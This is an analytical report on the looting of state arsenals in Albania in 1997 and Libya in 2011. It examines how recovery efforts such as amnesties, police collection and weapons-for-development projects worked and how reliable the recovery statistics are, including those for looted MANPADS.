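# Recovering looted state arsenals: Albania after 1997 and Libya after 2011

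## How Albania and Libya lost control of their arsenals

In March 1997 crowds in Albania looted most of the army's depots, which stored weapons, ammunition and explosives. In 2011, during the uprising against Muammar Qaddafi, rebels and looters emptied depots across Libya. Much of what they took in both countries was small arms and light weapons, which one person or a small crew can carry and use, from pistols and rifles to mortars and portable missiles. Governments and foreign donors then spent years trying to get the weapons back. Their chances of recovering them depended a good deal on how the weapons had left state hands and who held them when the recovery began.

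### A country armed against invasion

Albania's communist government, which Enver Hoxha led from the end of the Second World War until his death in 1985, prepared for an invasion that never came. According to Country Studies' *Evolution of National Security Policy*, part of a Library of Congress survey, the government feared that Greece and Yugoslavia would agree to divide Albania, and for many years it thought a superpower might attack from the Adriatic. Albania broke with its Soviet protector in 1961 and lost Chinese aid in 1978. The country was too small for its army to retreat across, but more than three-quarters of it was hilly or mountainous, so the government planned to fight a conventional defence first and then a guerrilla war against the occupier.

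That plan required civilians who could shoot. According to Country Studies' *National Security*, the People's Army combined professional officers and conscripts with reserves and citizens who had paramilitary training. Secondary school pupils trained full-time for one month of each academic year and university students for two, according to Country Studies' *Albania Paramilitary Training*. Men had to train for twelve days a year until age fifty, and women for seven days a year until forty. The course covered small arms, demolition and guerrilla tactics, and as many as 200,000 young people took it each year, in a country of about three million.

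It also needed weapons within reach of those civilians. According to StrategyPage's *Balkans* (2000), the government kept the stockpile so that it could arm the population if an enemy invaded. By the end of communist rule the depots held more than 100,000 tonnes of munitions and weapons of Albanian, Chinese and Soviet origin, according to GICHD, a demining centre in Geneva. Some of this lay in tunnels under the mountains. Officials and aid workers interviewed for Mugumya's *From Exchanging Weapons for Development to Security Sector Reform in Albania* (2004), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, said that Albanian factories sent their guns to local warehouses around the country. They also said that a communist-era law let border communities, especially in the north, keep their own arms, including automatic weapons. These are recollections, and not all of them can be right.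 The same interviews include a claim that planners allowed 72 bullets for every square metre of Albania, which would be about two trillion rounds. But local storage fits what the other sources describe, and it meant that few Albanians lived far from a depot in 1997.

After 1991 the fear of invasion faded, but the stocks stayed where they were, and Albania could no longer maintain the depots properly. In the early 1990s the military press complained of unexcused absences and neglected duties among the troops. A Western diplomat told The Christian Science Monitor that by 1997 soldiers earned about two dollars a month (*How a Besieged Leader Fights Mobs With Mobs*).

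### The pyramid schemes

Albania lost control of its arms depots in a financial crisis caused by the collapse of pyramid schemes. A pyramid scheme pays early investors with money from later ones, and it fails once new deposits no longer cover what it owes. *The Rise and Fall of the Pyramid Schemes in Albania* (Jarvis 2000), a study for the International Monetary Fund, explains why the schemes attracted so many Albanians. Most had no experience of markets, and the state banks were slow and widely distrusted. There was also a useful informal lending market, which made it hard to tell fraudulent companies from honest ones.

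Until the end of 1995 the companies offered interest of 4 to 5 per cent a month. New schemes with no real investments entered in 1996 and forced rates up. Two of them, Xhafferi and Populli, drew more than a million depositors within a few months. By November Xhafferi was promising to triple a deposit in three months. People sold their homes and farmers sold their livestock to invest. At the peak the schemes owed depositors, on paper, about $1.2 billion, or almost half of Albania's annual output.

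The government was close enough to the schemes to share the blame for them. Several of the large companies had helped pay for the ruling Democratic Party's 1996 election campaign, and President Sali Berisha defended them in public. In November 1996 the Prime Minister accepted an anniversary medal from the largest, VEFA. The collapse began that month, on the 19th, when a scheme called Sude stopped paying. In January 1997 Sude and a bigger company, Gjallica, declared bankruptcy, and riots broke out. The worst were in the southern port of Vlora, where Gjallica was based.

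Ministers froze the bank accounts of Xhafferi and Populli, whose depositors later got back about half of their money, but refused to cover losses from the state budget. Jarvis thinks the refusal was right and made the later economic recovery much easier. In the short run, it left a government with very little authority facing many ruined people. Many Albanians already believed that the Democratic Party had rigged the May 1996 elections. The government resigned in early March, and by then, Jarvis writes, the army and police "had mostly deserted".

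### March 1997: who entered the depots

Skender Minxhozi reported from Tirana in September 1997 that people had broken into 90 per cent of the army's warehouses and taken enormous quantities of arms in the first two weeks of March (AIM, *Albania*, 1997). They also took things they had no use for. Farmers in the south towed old MiG-19 fighters home behind tractors and stood guard over them. In the town of Lushnja, looters, most of them children, opened a store of low-level radioactive material. Global Initiative's *Unburying guns from Albania's past* repeats the official count of 549,775 stolen weapons, but other estimates are higher.

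Looters took Albania's weapons without much fighting. In the south, protesters and rebels demanding Berisha's resignation walked into barracks whose soldiers would not resist. About a week after the government lost control of the southern town of Saranda, civilians near Shkodra in the north prepared to storm a depot and found it unguarded. A young man who joined the raid on a depot near Lezha told The Christian Science Monitor that a few soldiers were there and left at once.

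He also said that someone at a petrol station had told him the storming would begin at eight o'clock, and that it did, which made him suspect the secret police. Others shared this suspicion. A retired general who had helped to organise the revolt in Saranda said that Berisha wanted people armed to provoke chaos, and a British priest near Shkodra had heard that generals were told to leave the depots open. These witnesses saw open depots but no orders to open them, and the general had been Berisha's opponent in the revolt. The doors would also have been open if badly paid soldiers had simply gone home. An Italian diplomatic source thought it highly unlikely that Berisha had planned the whole insurgency. There is better evidence that his party armed its own supporters. A Western diplomat described guns being handed out at party headquarters in Tirana, and lists that surfaced later in 1997 recorded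 about four thousand weapons issued to members and sympathisers, including members of parliament.

The people who took guns included rebels in the south and Berisha's supporters in the north and the capital. Humanitarian Practice Network's *Albania (May 1997)* (1997) noted that the looting of army and police depots had armed criminal groups along with civilians. Mugumya's interviewees also mentioned people who meant to sell the guns abroad and others who wanted them for the cause of ethnic Albanians in Kosovo and Macedonia. Many more people seem to have taken a rifle because it was there and the neighbours had one. The administrator of the Elbasan region told Mugumya that he had ended up with a pistol and an AK-47 and his wife with another AK-47, "and we wondered why we needed all these guns". The Christian Science Monitor's *Albania Teeters, Revolt Widens* reported that the street price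 of a Kalashnikov in Vlora had fallen as low as one dollar. At that price there was little point in selling one locally, and most households put theirs away.

The violence of those months killed about 2,000 people, through gang fights, other crimes and accidents with weapons. Some died in the depots. GICHD reproduces a list of 24 accidental explosions at Albanian munitions sites between 1979 and 2021, taken from a database of the Small Arms Survey, a research centre in Geneva. Twenty of them happened in 1997, with 139 recorded deaths, including 30 at Gjegjan, 27 at Burrel and 23 at Qafe Shtame. The total is rough, because one site has no figure and one entry, with 16 deaths, has no location and may duplicate another. The list also shows fewer people injured than killed, which is odd for explosions and suggests that many injuries went unrecorded.

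Small Arms Survey's *Taking Stock of Excess Stockpiles* (2014) attributes most such explosions in south-east Europe before 2000 to crime, such as theft from badly secured stores. That fits what happened in Albania in 1997, when untrained people pulled apart stacks of shells and explosives that had been poorly maintained for years. The danger continued after the looting. Tirana Times' *Five Albanian soldiers injured in shell explosion* reports an accident years later during the removal of hundreds of shells that had lain at the old Gjegjan base since 1997.

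### What Qaddafi had bought

Libya's government had money to import weapons, and its depots held vast amounts of rifles, machine guns and munitions. Foreign governments worried most about its shoulder-fired missiles, which are guided anti-aircraft missiles that one person or a small team can carry and launch. Specialists call them MANPADS, for man-portable air-defence systems. Such a missile can bring down an airliner and fits on the back seat of a car.

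Small Arms Survey's *Missing Missiles* (2015) gives the fullest account of Libya's shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. A contractor for the US State Department gathered data from more than 80 ammunition storage sites in 2011 and traced shipments of at least 17,546 missiles, which Libya had acquired between 1973 and 1986. The UN mission in Libya put the figure at 18,156. Nearly all were the Strela-2M, a Soviet design from the early 1970s that NATO calls the SA-7b. The Soviet Union had made 88 per cent of them and Bulgaria most of the rest. Both figures count imports. By 2011 Libyan forces had fired some of the missiles in training and combat and passed others on to foreign clients, so the depots held fewer, though how many fewer is unknown.

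A working weapon of this type has three parts: a missile sealed in a launch tube, a reusable launcher called a gripstock that the operator attaches to the tube, and a battery that supplies power before launch. The missile cannot fire as designed without the gripstock, so a looter who took only a tube could not use it in the ordinary way. Armies usually buy several missiles for each gripstock, so the 17,546 missiles amounted to fewer than 17,546 usable weapons.

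### The Libyan depots in 2011

Libya's eastern depots fell first, in early 2011, when opponents of Qaddafi overran and looted them. They took dozens and possibly hundreds of shoulder-fired missiles and key components, along with far larger numbers of ordinary weapons. Press photographs from those weeks show how little the fighters knew about the missiles. Militiamen went on patrol with missile tubes but without the gripstocks needed to fire them. Near the town of Ajdabiya, one man aimed a tube at Qaddafi's ground troops while holding it upside down. It had no gripstock, and the missile inside was useless against targets below an altitude of about 24 metres.

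The same thing happened elsewhere as the war went on. Photographs from depots near Ajdabiya, Ras Lanuf and Tripoli show unpacked launch tubes and batteries lying among crates and rubbish. The Small Arms Survey found such scenes until at least September 2011. C. J. Chivers of The New York Times reached a depot at Ga'a, in the west, shortly after looters had been through it. The markings he recorded there belonged to shipments totalling 5,270 missiles.

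By June 2011 two mine-clearing organisations, the British-based Mines Advisory Group and the Swiss Foundation for Mine Action, had surveyed depots in rebel territory in Libya. They told the Associated Press, in a report that ran with WBUR's *NATO Air Strikes Continue In Tripoli*, that almost all showed clear signs of looting. The Swiss group's director of operations described the sites as "either partially destroyed or picked clean". His teams had seen no shoulder-fired missiles, and he guessed that looters had taken those first because they were worth the most. The British group had found four. Hardly any inventory documents survived, so nobody could work out what was missing from a given depot, let alone who had it.

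Sites stayed open for so long, in some places for more than half a year, mainly because of the war. In June Qaddafi's forces still held the great majority of the missiles, so depots went on changing hands for months, and each one fell to whichever fighters were nearby. Those fighters had no common command that could post guards, and they were short of weapons, which gave them more reason to empty a store than to lock it. NATO aircraft bombed dozens of munitions sites, which destroyed an unknown number of missiles but could not secure whatever survived. There were very few specialists on the ground. In June the Swiss group had 35 disposal experts in the country and the British group had three workers, and both kept away from active fighting. The Small Arms Survey calls the lack of security "pervasive (if predictable)", and it is hard to see who in Libya could have provided security that spring.

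### Who held the weapons afterwards

Albania had a functioning state again fairly soon. An Italian-led multinational force arrived in April 1997, and elections in June and July brought in a coalition government led by the Socialist Fatos Nano. By the autumn, according to Refworld's *Selected Political and Human Rights Issues*, the police had regained control of most main roads and towns. Gangs persisted in several southern towns, however, and a traveller writing in Chatham House's *Power to the people* (1998) doubted that the government's authority in the remoter highlands would survive any firm attempt to exercise it. The same traveller passed armed police checkpoints at the edge of each town and saw no other guns in public, although large quantities remained in attics and cellars, held by families who mostly belonged to no armed organisation.

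Libya's weapons went to organised groups that kept them, and no single authority replaced the old state. Three years after the looting, the UN Panel of Experts, which reports to the Security Council on breaches of the Libya sanctions, found that armed groups with weak or no links to the national authorities still held thousands of shoulder-fired missiles. Weapons at military bases were not secure either. In 2014 the Islamist group Ansar al-Sharia captured a base in Benghazi and posted pictures of the launch tubes it had seized.

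This difference determines which recovery methods a government can use. In *'You Have Removed the Devil From Our Door'*, an assessment of a UN collection project in Albania, Faltas and Paes (2003) argue that a collection programme needs incentives, threats and persuasion together. The mildest incentive is an amnesty, a fixed period in which people can hand in illegal weapons without prosecution. A buyback also pays the individual who hands in a weapon. Weapons for development, which UN agencies worked out largely in Albania, instead rewards the whole community with public works such as a road. The usual measure of success is the recovery rate, the number of weapons recovered divided by the number looted. It is reliable only if both counts are. Weapons that a programme misses can contribute to leakage, the movement of looted weapons to criminals, armed groups or other countries.

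An amnesty persuades people to hand in weapons only if the police can arrest those who still have them when it ends. Albania's new government could at least threaten arrests, and it was dealing with households, many of which had little need for all their guns. Libyan armed groups faced rivals with arsenals of their own. Faltas and Paes warn that handing in weapons can make people less safe if it upsets the balance between rivals, and a Libyan commander who disarmed first would have had no state to protect him.

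## How many weapons were taken and how many came back

Albania's government reports that it recovered 40.5 per cent of the weapons looted in 1997, which is probably close to the true figure. For Libya, press reports such as Government Executive's *Long haul for U.S. to secure weapons stockpiles in Libya* give American figures of about 5,000 shoulder-fired missiles and components secured and some 20,000 missiles acquired. Dividing the first by the second gives 25 per cent, but this percentage means very little because the two figures count different things.

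A recovery rate makes sense only if the weapons counted as recovered come from the same set as the weapons counted as taken. Suppose looters take 1,000 rifles from a depot and the police later collect 400 of them, which is a rate of 40 per cent. If the police also count 100 shotguns that were never in the depot, the rate rises to 50 per cent, although they have found no more army rifles. If the looters also took another 250 rifles that were missing from the army's books, the true rate is only 32 per cent.

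### Albania's official figures

The Government of Albania's *Small Arms and Light Weapons, Their Ammunition and Explosives Control Strategy*, which covers 2019 to 2024, gives totals for what looters took and what the state had collected by June 2005. It gives a recovery rate only for weapons, so the other two rates and the last column are calculated from its totals.

| | Looted in 1997 | Collected, March 1997 to June 2005 | Recovery rate | Not recovered |
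|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 549,775 | 222,918 | 40.5% | 326,857 |
| Rounds of ammunition | 839,310,038 | 118,134,222 | 14.1% | 721,175,816 |
| Explosive items | 16,000,000 | 1,539,828 | 9.6% | 14,460,172 |

The government's total of collected weapons probably includes some that the police gathered or seized before the first amnesty. The government presents the total as the result of two amnesties, but its count starts in March 1997, seventeen months before the first one.

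Most of the recovered weapons came back in the first five years. According to StrategyPage (2002), the Albanian police said in January 2002 that they had recovered around 180,000 weapons, or 33 per cent of the official total looted. That is an average of about 3,100 a month since the looting. Over the next three and a half years, the average fell to about 1,000 a month. A third amnesty, in early 2017, brought in 1,603 firearms. Even if all of them had been looted from depots in 1997, they would have raised the recovery rate by only 0.3 percentage points. The strategy still uses the 2005 totals, and GICHD lists the same three figures for what looters took.

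The recovery rates for ammunition and explosives are much less reliable than the rate for weapons. Albanians fired a great many rounds in 1997, so some of the 721 million missing rounds could never be returned. Fire also destroyed some munitions. Brown writes in *The Munitions Challenge in Albania* that some 16 ammunition storage areas were "set ablaze" in the unrest. If officials calculated losses by subtracting what was left in the depots from what the books listed, they counted shells destroyed in the fires as looted.

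The reported weight is also inconsistent with the official count. Brown puts the looted ammunition and explosives at several thousand tons, but 839 million Kalashnikov cartridges, at about 16 grams each, would weigh more than 13,000 tonnes even without the explosives. Either Brown's figure is imprecise or the official count is too high. The round figure of 16 million explosive items looks like an estimate, while the unrounded weapons total appears to come from depot ledgers.

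### The higher estimates

Other accounts say that looters took 600,000 or 650,000 weapons. The United Nations published both figures in the same week, shortly after Jayantha Dhanapala, its Under-Secretary-General for Disarmament Affairs, visited Gramsh, a district in central Albania where the UN was testing a weapons-for-development program. The United Nations' *Press Briefing by Under-Secretary-General for Disarmament Affairs* (1999), a summary of what he told reporters in New York on 20 September, gives the figure as 650,000. The United Nations' *Small Arms Destroyed at Public Ceremony in Albania* (1999), a press release his department issued a day later, gives it as "some 600,000". Neither document gives a source for its figure.

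The higher figure is hard to trust because the briefing summary it comes from is wrong by a factor of about 700 on another quantity. The summary gives 100,000 tons as the amount of ammunition the Gramsh project collected, which is about as much as the whole country's depots held at the end of communist rule. The Small Arms Survey (2002) gives 137 tonnes for Gramsh in a table of collection programmes.

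The figure of 600,000 has remained in wider use. Brown writes of "over 600,000 weapons", and Mugumya gives a range of 500,000 to 600,000. Faltas and Paes, who had the cooperation of the Albanian police, used about 550,000. StrategyPage thought the police figure might be conservative. It could be, because an army that was already neglecting its depots may not have kept complete records, and the official total would omit any unrecorded weapons. The choice of figure does not change the recovery rate much. The 222,918 weapons collected by 2005 are 37 per cent of 600,000 and 34 per cent of 650,000.

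### What the police counted as a weapon

The count of recovered weapons also has problems. Faltas and Paes examined the UN project that began in 2002, in which villages competed for public works by handing in guns. The project accepted hunting weapons, air guns, signal guns and broken guns, and in one case counted each spare anti-aircraft gun barrel as a weapon. People the evaluators interviewed in Vlora and Tirana guessed that up to a third of the weapons were damaged or badly corroded. The project's total also included 191 weapons, about 3 per cent, that the police had confiscated.

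Not all of this matters for the recovery rate. A rusty army rifle is still a looted weapon that the state has got back. Collecting it may even be useful, because owners can use broken guns for spare parts, as a comment by the evaluation's publisher points out. An air gun, however, almost certainly never came from an army depot. The rifles that border families had kept under the communist-era law did not come from the depots either. If a family handed in one of these rifles after 1997, the police could easily have counted it as a recovered looted weapon.

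The competition could not have distorted the national figures much by itself, because its expected total of 8,500 weapons was less than 4 per cent of everything the state collected. It is harder to know whether the police counted as generously elsewhere, since no independent monitor checked their work. Police in the Korca prefecture said they had brought in weapons from other prefectures to meet a quota from their ministry. That would credit the wrong district, but it would inflate the national total only if both places counted the same gun. The project's weapons adviser told Faltas and Paes that officials could have counted weapons twice, but that others would easily have noticed. The evaluators found no evidence of double counting.

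Some evidence also supports the police. Dhanapala said that most of the weapons collected in Gramsh had come from the raided depots and that none could be traced to another country. The Ministry of Defence recorded serial numbers as weapons came in. A major there admitted to inaccuracies, but such a list would let someone compare the collected weapons with any surviving depot records.

These doubts could lower the estimated recovery rate of 40.5 per cent. If one in ten of the collected weapons had never been in a depot, the rate would fall to 36.5 per cent. If, in addition, looters had taken 650,000 weapons in total, it would fall to 31 per cent. So Albania recovered roughly three to four of every ten looted weapons, and the higher end is more likely.

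### Where the rest of Albania's weapons went

That left about 327,000 weapons missing in 2005. Some had gone abroad, some no longer worked or no longer existed, and many were still in Albanian homes. Faltas and Paes estimated in 2003 that about 200,000 illegal military weapons remained in the country. Officials and aid workers gave Mugumya the same figure that November and said another 200,000 had gone to support the cause of ethnic Albanians in Kosovo and Macedonia.

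These estimates give a rough balance for late 2003. There is no police total for that date, so the number recovered by then must lie between the totals for January 2002 and June 2005.

| Albania's looted weapons, late 2003 | Number |
|---|---|
| Looted in 1997 (official total) | 549,775 |
| Recovered by the state, including some seizures | 180,000 to 223,000 |
| Still held illegally in Albania | about 200,000 |
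| Remainder: exported, destroyed or lost | about 127,000 to 170,000 |

The table has no separate line for seizures because the police counted at least some seized weapons in their collection statistics, and a separate line would count those weapons twice. If the police left other seized weapons out of the statistics, the remainder is smaller than the table suggests.

The remainder is well short of the 200,000 weapons that Mugumya's interviewees thought had gone to Kosovo and Macedonia, and it also has to include guns that broke, burned or ended up in rivers. Their account requires looters to have taken about 600,000 weapons, of which the state recovered a third, fighters abroad received a third and Albanians kept a third. Three equal shares of a round number look more like a rough estimate than a count. Faltas and Paes also describe a considerable flow of arms to Kosovo around 1999, so large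 exports are not in doubt. But if the official total is right, the number exported and the number kept in Albania must each be below 200,000.

The estimate of how many weapons stayed in Albania is also weak. Faltas and Paes cite no survey for it, though they used it to calculate that complete disarmament would cost $80 million at the UN project's prices. It amounts to one military weapon for every fifteen Albanians. When Albanian researchers polled 569 people in seven prefectures in 2002, the vast majority said there were no weapons in their home, but in the northern prefecture of Lezha 36 per cent admitted to having one. The poll began in late August, after the amnesty had expired on the 4th of that month, so anyone who still had a weapon had good reason to deny it. The poll therefore cannot show whether the estimate is right.

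Public officials sometimes ignored the recoveries and exports. About ten years after the looting, Tirana Times quoted the deputy defence minister, Petrit Karabina, as saying that civilians held over 500,000 light weapons. That is nearly as many as looters took, even though his government had by then recorded more than 220,000 as collected. He may have been including guns from other sources, but more likely he was repeating the 1997 figure as if it were current.

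### Libya's 20,000 missiles

There is not even a rough recovery rate for most of Libya's looted weapons. The Small Arms Survey says only that anti-government forces seized tens of thousands of small arms, light weapons and other munitions, and that thousands more lay unguarded in abandoned stores. Shoulder-fired missiles received far more attention, and discussion of them centered on one number.

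The figure of 20,000 shoulder-fired missiles came from General Carter Ham, the head of the US military's Africa Command, who testified in Washington on 7 April 2011. According to the transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2011), he told Senator Kay Hagan that there were "perhaps as many as 20,000" in Libya when the operation began. Later he told Senator Jeanne Shaheen that there had been "as many as 20,000 of these types of weapons" before the conflict. Both times he gave the number as an upper limit on what was in the country in 2011. He also said that many of the missiles were unaccounted for, but not how many.

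American officials later explained that Ham had meant major components, such as missiles or gripstocks, not complete weapons, so 20,000 items would make far fewer usable weapons.

By August the meaning of the number had changed again, and The Washington Times (2011) was describing it as the American estimate of all the missiles Qaddafi had imported during his rule. The article also quoted a Ms Lachman, whose teams in Libya had not seen "close to 20,000 of them on the ground". Shapiro (2012), the US assistant secretary of state responsible for the programme, likewise said in the speech *Addressing the Challenge of MANPADS Proliferation* that the regime had acquired approximately 20,000 over four decades. Meanwhile, Good Morning America had run a story whose headline described all 20,000 as missing, although Ham had been estimating how many Libya might have owned.

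The shipment records give a better idea of how many missiles Libya bought. Packing slips in the crates showed the size of the whole delivery, so investigators could add up deliveries even where most of the crates were gone. The American contractor's total of 17,546 came from such records, and the UN mission's 18,156 is about 3 per cent higher. The contractor separately listed another 760 missiles for vehicle-mounted launchers. It also warned that some deliveries might have arrived incomplete, which would make its total too high.

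Other evidence suggests that the contractor's total was too low. According to the Small Arms Survey, all the shoulder-fired missiles that Chivers documented at the Ga'a depot came from Bulgarian and Yugoslav deliveries totalling 5,270. Yet the contractor's list has only 2,026 missiles from Bulgaria and 22 from Yugoslavia. The Small Arms Survey cites Ga'a in support of the import totals, and it does support their general scale, but either the markings there overstated the deliveries or the contractor missed at least 3,200 missiles. If the contractor did miss them, Libya imported nearly 21,000, and 20,000 was about right as an estimate of imports, whether or not Ham meant it as one.

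### Why 5,000 out of 20,000 is not a quarter

In his February 2012 speech, Shapiro said that teams of Libyans and foreign specialists had so far helped to "identify, recover, and secure approximately 5,000 MANPADS and components". This figure mixes complete weapons with parts. A team that found a missile in one bunker and a gripstock in another may have counted them as two items, so the total could include nearly 5,000 missiles or many fewer.

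The figure of 20,000, as Shapiro used it, includes all the missiles Libya had acquired since the 1970s, but a recovery rate should be calculated from the number that looters took. Some of the 20,000 could never have been recovered from looters. Libya had used missiles in training and transferred others abroad before the looting began, and Shapiro added that bad storage had probably ruined more. NATO's bombing destroyed others. He said that American teams repeatedly reached sites where they knew missiles had been stored and found them "completely obliterated". Rebels also fired missiles at Qaddafi's ground troops.

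Many of the 5,000 items had probably never been looted. The teams searched more than 120 ammunition storage areas and over 1,500 bunkers, so they were looking mainly where the Libyan army had kept its weapons. Missiles still in their bunkers in September 2011 were at risk and worth securing, but they had not been stolen. The Small Arms Survey says that looters took "hundreds, possibly thousands" of missiles from government depots. Calculating a true recovery rate would require the number of missiles looted and the number recovered from looters, and neither is known.

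The Small Arms Survey reports that a British official put the number of missiles still unaccounted for in 2013 at between 3,000 and 12,000. The import records help to test both ends of that range. If all 5,000 secured items were missiles, subtracting them from the contractor's 17,546 leaves 12,546. For 12,000 to be missing, Libya could have used up, given away or lost to bombing only about 550 missiles in forty years and a war, which is hard to believe. For 3,000 to be missing, about 9,500 must have gone in those ways. If many of the 5,000 items were gripstocks or batteries, there are more missiles to account for, and the top of the range becomes more plausible.

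The British range also shows that the 25 per cent figure is not very informative. If all the secured items were missiles, they made up between 29 and 63 per cent of the missiles either secured or still unaccounted for. Later work secured more missiles, but the Small Arms Survey could not establish how many or in what condition. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, when Ham returned to the Senate committee in March 2013, he said that "many thousands" of the missiles and other weapons remained unaccounted for. That estimate does not separate the missiles from the other weapons.

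Shapiro had already told his audience that the United States did not know how many missiles were missing "and probably never will". To narrow the range, crews would have to clear unexploded bombs from the ruined depots, then dig through the rubble and count the missiles underneath. That count would still leave out missiles held by militias, whose commanders had no reason to let anyone see their stocks.

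## Amnesties and police collection in Albania

Albania recovered most of the weapons it collected without offering rewards for them. The state had collected 222,918 weapons by June 2005, and Faltas and Paes credit only about 20,000 of these to the three UN projects that rewarded communities with public works. The police collected the rest, about nine-tenths of the total, by accepting weapons under an amnesty and by seizing them.

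The foreign troops who arrived in April 1997 took no part in collecting the looted weapons. UN Security Council Resolution 1101 authorised the Italian-led force to help humanitarian aid arrive safely and to create secure conditions for international organisations in Albania. Its mandate did not include disarming civilians or retrieving the army's weapons. The troops left in August 1997, a year before Albania had a law on weapons collection.

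### The law of August 1998

On 5 August 1998, seventeen months after the looting, Albania adopted Law 8388 on the collection of weapons and ammunition. Anyone who handed in an illegal weapon before 4 August 2002 would not be prosecuted for having kept it. The law also set out how the police should collect weapons and provided for a category of businessmen to register theirs. The Government of Albania says the amnesty was meant to avoid mass punishment of its citizens. The courts could not have tried everyone who had a looted weapon.

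About 250 officials ran the collection. A national steering committee under the deputy prime minister oversaw a team at the Ministry of Public Order in Tirana and specialists in the offices of the twelve prefects, who represent the central government in the regions. Most of the officials learned the job as they went. Around the time collection began in Gramsh district, in the winter of 1998–99, people were throwing boxes of ammunition out of third-floor windows and sending children to the collection sites with guns and unexploded munitions. The police did not know what to do. On the first day, a British officer from a NATO bomb-disposal team made more than 30 unstable items safe. He and his successors then taught the Albanians how to handle what they collected. By 2002 their practice was much safer, though it still fell short of international standards.

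### How the police collected a weapon

Faltas and Paes describe how collection worked in 2002. The police came to a village on a set day, usually in the morning, and people carried their weapons to the road or the square. Officers recorded the type, quantity and serial numbers of each person's weapons, and the names of those who agreed to give them. They also asked whether people had any other government property. In the early afternoon police vehicles took the weapons to the army, which chose the storage site and registered the serial numbers at the Ministry of Defence. According to RFE/RL, the ministry reserved the right to keep any weapons it chose, so surrendered weapons could return to the army's stocks.

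The police also went door to door, asking people whether they had illegal weapons and collecting signed statements from those who said they had none. Shkelqim Sina, the weapons adviser to the UN project that began in 2002, worried that some policemen preferred to collect signatures because they had to record, carry and hand over any gun they found, but he did not say whether he had seen this happen.

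The Ministry of Public Order set weapons collection quotas for the police for the period before August 2002. Police in Korca, in the south-east, said they had filled theirs with weapons from elsewhere. This could partly explain why government figures showed that they had recovered at least 75 per cent of the weapons looted in the area, compared with the national figure of 33 per cent that StrategyPage reported in January 2002. The Korca police had also told the UN project several times that there was nothing left to collect locally. When they realised that communities could win public works, they said they would find a way to collect weapons after all, but the project left Korca out.

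Because no outside body monitored the police collection, Faltas and Paes could not rule out that some officers had kept weapons for themselves or put undue pressure on owners, though they found no evidence of either. They thought field staff of the OSCE, a European security organisation, could have monitored it.

The 2002 poll in seven prefectures suggests that many owners felt pressure to give up their weapons. Among people who had once had more weapons, 68 per cent said the police had taken the others. In the northern prefectures of Lezha and Kukes, fear of the police was the most common reason for giving up a weapon, while nobody in Gjirokaster or Vlora, in the south, mentioned it. Even so, only 14 per cent of people in Lezha and nobody in Kukes called the police efficient. Across the whole sample, the most common reasons were that people no longer needed the weapon or that a campaign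 had persuaded them.

### The deadline of 4 August 2002

In January 2002 the deputy prime minister, Skender Gjinushi, told a workshop in Tirana that the state should strengthen its measures against illegal weapons as soon as the amnesty expired. On 24 June he announced that the government would not extend it. Television stations reported the deadline, and few of the people polled were unaware of it.

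The UN project started collecting in April in five of the twelve prefectures. In mid-June its staff noted that the work was going badly in four of those five. The pace then changed, and Faltas and Paes give the project's totals and the percentage change between the two periods, which are enough to calculate approximate amounts.

| Collected by the UN project, 2002 | April to June | July to 4 August | Change |
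|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | about 2,800 | about 3,700 | +31% |
| Explosive items | about 11,800 | about 37,200 | +214% |
| Rounds of ammunition | about 610,000 | about 590,000 | −4% |

The later period lasted only five weeks, so the weekly intake of weapons more than tripled. Even ammunition came in about two and a half times as fast as before.

Faltas and Paes attribute the surge to the project's publicity campaign, which had been building for months, and to the expectation that the police would arrest anyone who still had a weapon after 4 August. Villages were also competing for public works, but these rewards cannot explain much of the increase. Explosives counted towards a reward only when villages tied on weapons, yet they increased the most. The police also collected similar amounts over the same months in the seven prefectures outside the project, where nobody offered rewards. The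 quotas probably explain part of the increase, because policemen who had to meet them before August had a reason to visit more homes in July.

The surge was not large compared with earlier years. If the seven other prefectures together matched the project's 6,453 weapons, the whole country collected about 13,000 in four months, or some 3,100 a month, which is about the average rate between the looting and January 2002. Faltas and Paes write that collection was much less successful before 2002, but the police totals support this only for the months or years just before. Police must have collected many of the weapons early in that period, when far more households had a spare one.

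### After the deadline

In a letter of 27 June, the UN project and senior officials from three ministries urged Gjinushi to have some holders of illegal weapons arrested and prosecuted, to publicise the cases and to apply the most severe penalties in the law. The state could not imprison every offender, so they also proposed short local amnesties wherever a community was willing to hand in more weapons. The government accepted the advice and sent parliament a bill to allow the local amnesties.

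At the end of July, after a struggle within the ruling Socialist Party, parliament voted in a new government under Fatos Nano. The new government did not act on any of this, and arrests and prosecutions for illegal possession did not noticeably increase. Very soon after 4 August it dissolved the collection structure, from the steering committee down to the specialists in the prefects' offices. It made some of the 250 officials redundant, including the police colonel who had led the work, and moved others to different duties. Some policemen began asking foreigners at the OSCE and the UN Development Programme (UNDP), which ran the project, what to do if somebody still wanted to hand in a gun. Bajram Ibraj, the general director of police, later admitted that the government had been slow to act, and blamed political divisions, a lack of resources and a heavy workload.

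By the autumn of 2003 the UN project had collected about 8,000 weapons. Only about 1,500 of these had come in since the amnesty deadline, fewer than half as many as in the last five weeks of the amnesty. The empty threat was probably only one cause of the slowdown. The trained officials had also left, and most local officials thought that the vast majority of weapons in civilian hands had already been collected.

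UNDP wanted to continue with a new project, but donors, including Sweden and the Netherlands, refused to fund it because they did not think it could work under the new government. Albanian officials then told the project's staff that the only option was another general amnesty, so the staff drafted one. Parliament passed it on 6 March 2003. It exempted from prosecution anyone who voluntarily handed in a weapon by 31 May 2005. It did not protect people who had used a weapon in a crime, or people whom the police caught with an undeclared weapon during a search.

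A companion law set up commissions in each region and let people leave weapons in public places anonymously. It also ordered a new police structure for collection, with about 30 officials instead of the earlier 250. The government had 30 days to create it, but six months later it still did not exist. Ordinary policemen without the training collected whatever came in, on top of their other duties.

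According to police totals, Albania recovered at most about 30,000 weapons in the nearly three years after the 2002 deadline, including weapons the police seized. The state's count rose by about 43,000 between January 2002 and June 2005, but roughly 13,000 of those weapons came in during the four months before the deadline. Recoveries after the deadline therefore averaged fewer than 900 a month, less than a third of the earlier pace.

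### Whether to keep offering amnesties

Faltas and Paes thought the 2003 amnesty made things worse. By the time it ended, eight years after the looting, people who still had army weapons would have come to see their impunity as normal and legitimate, and a later government would find it very difficult to prosecute them. An owner who ignored the 2002 deadline lost nothing, and seven months later parliament gave him another two years, so he had little reason to take the next deadline seriously. Faltas and Paes also suspected that UNDP had promoted the law mainly to keep its own project going. The project manager, Lawrence Doczy, told them that the law was the only measure parliament would pass.

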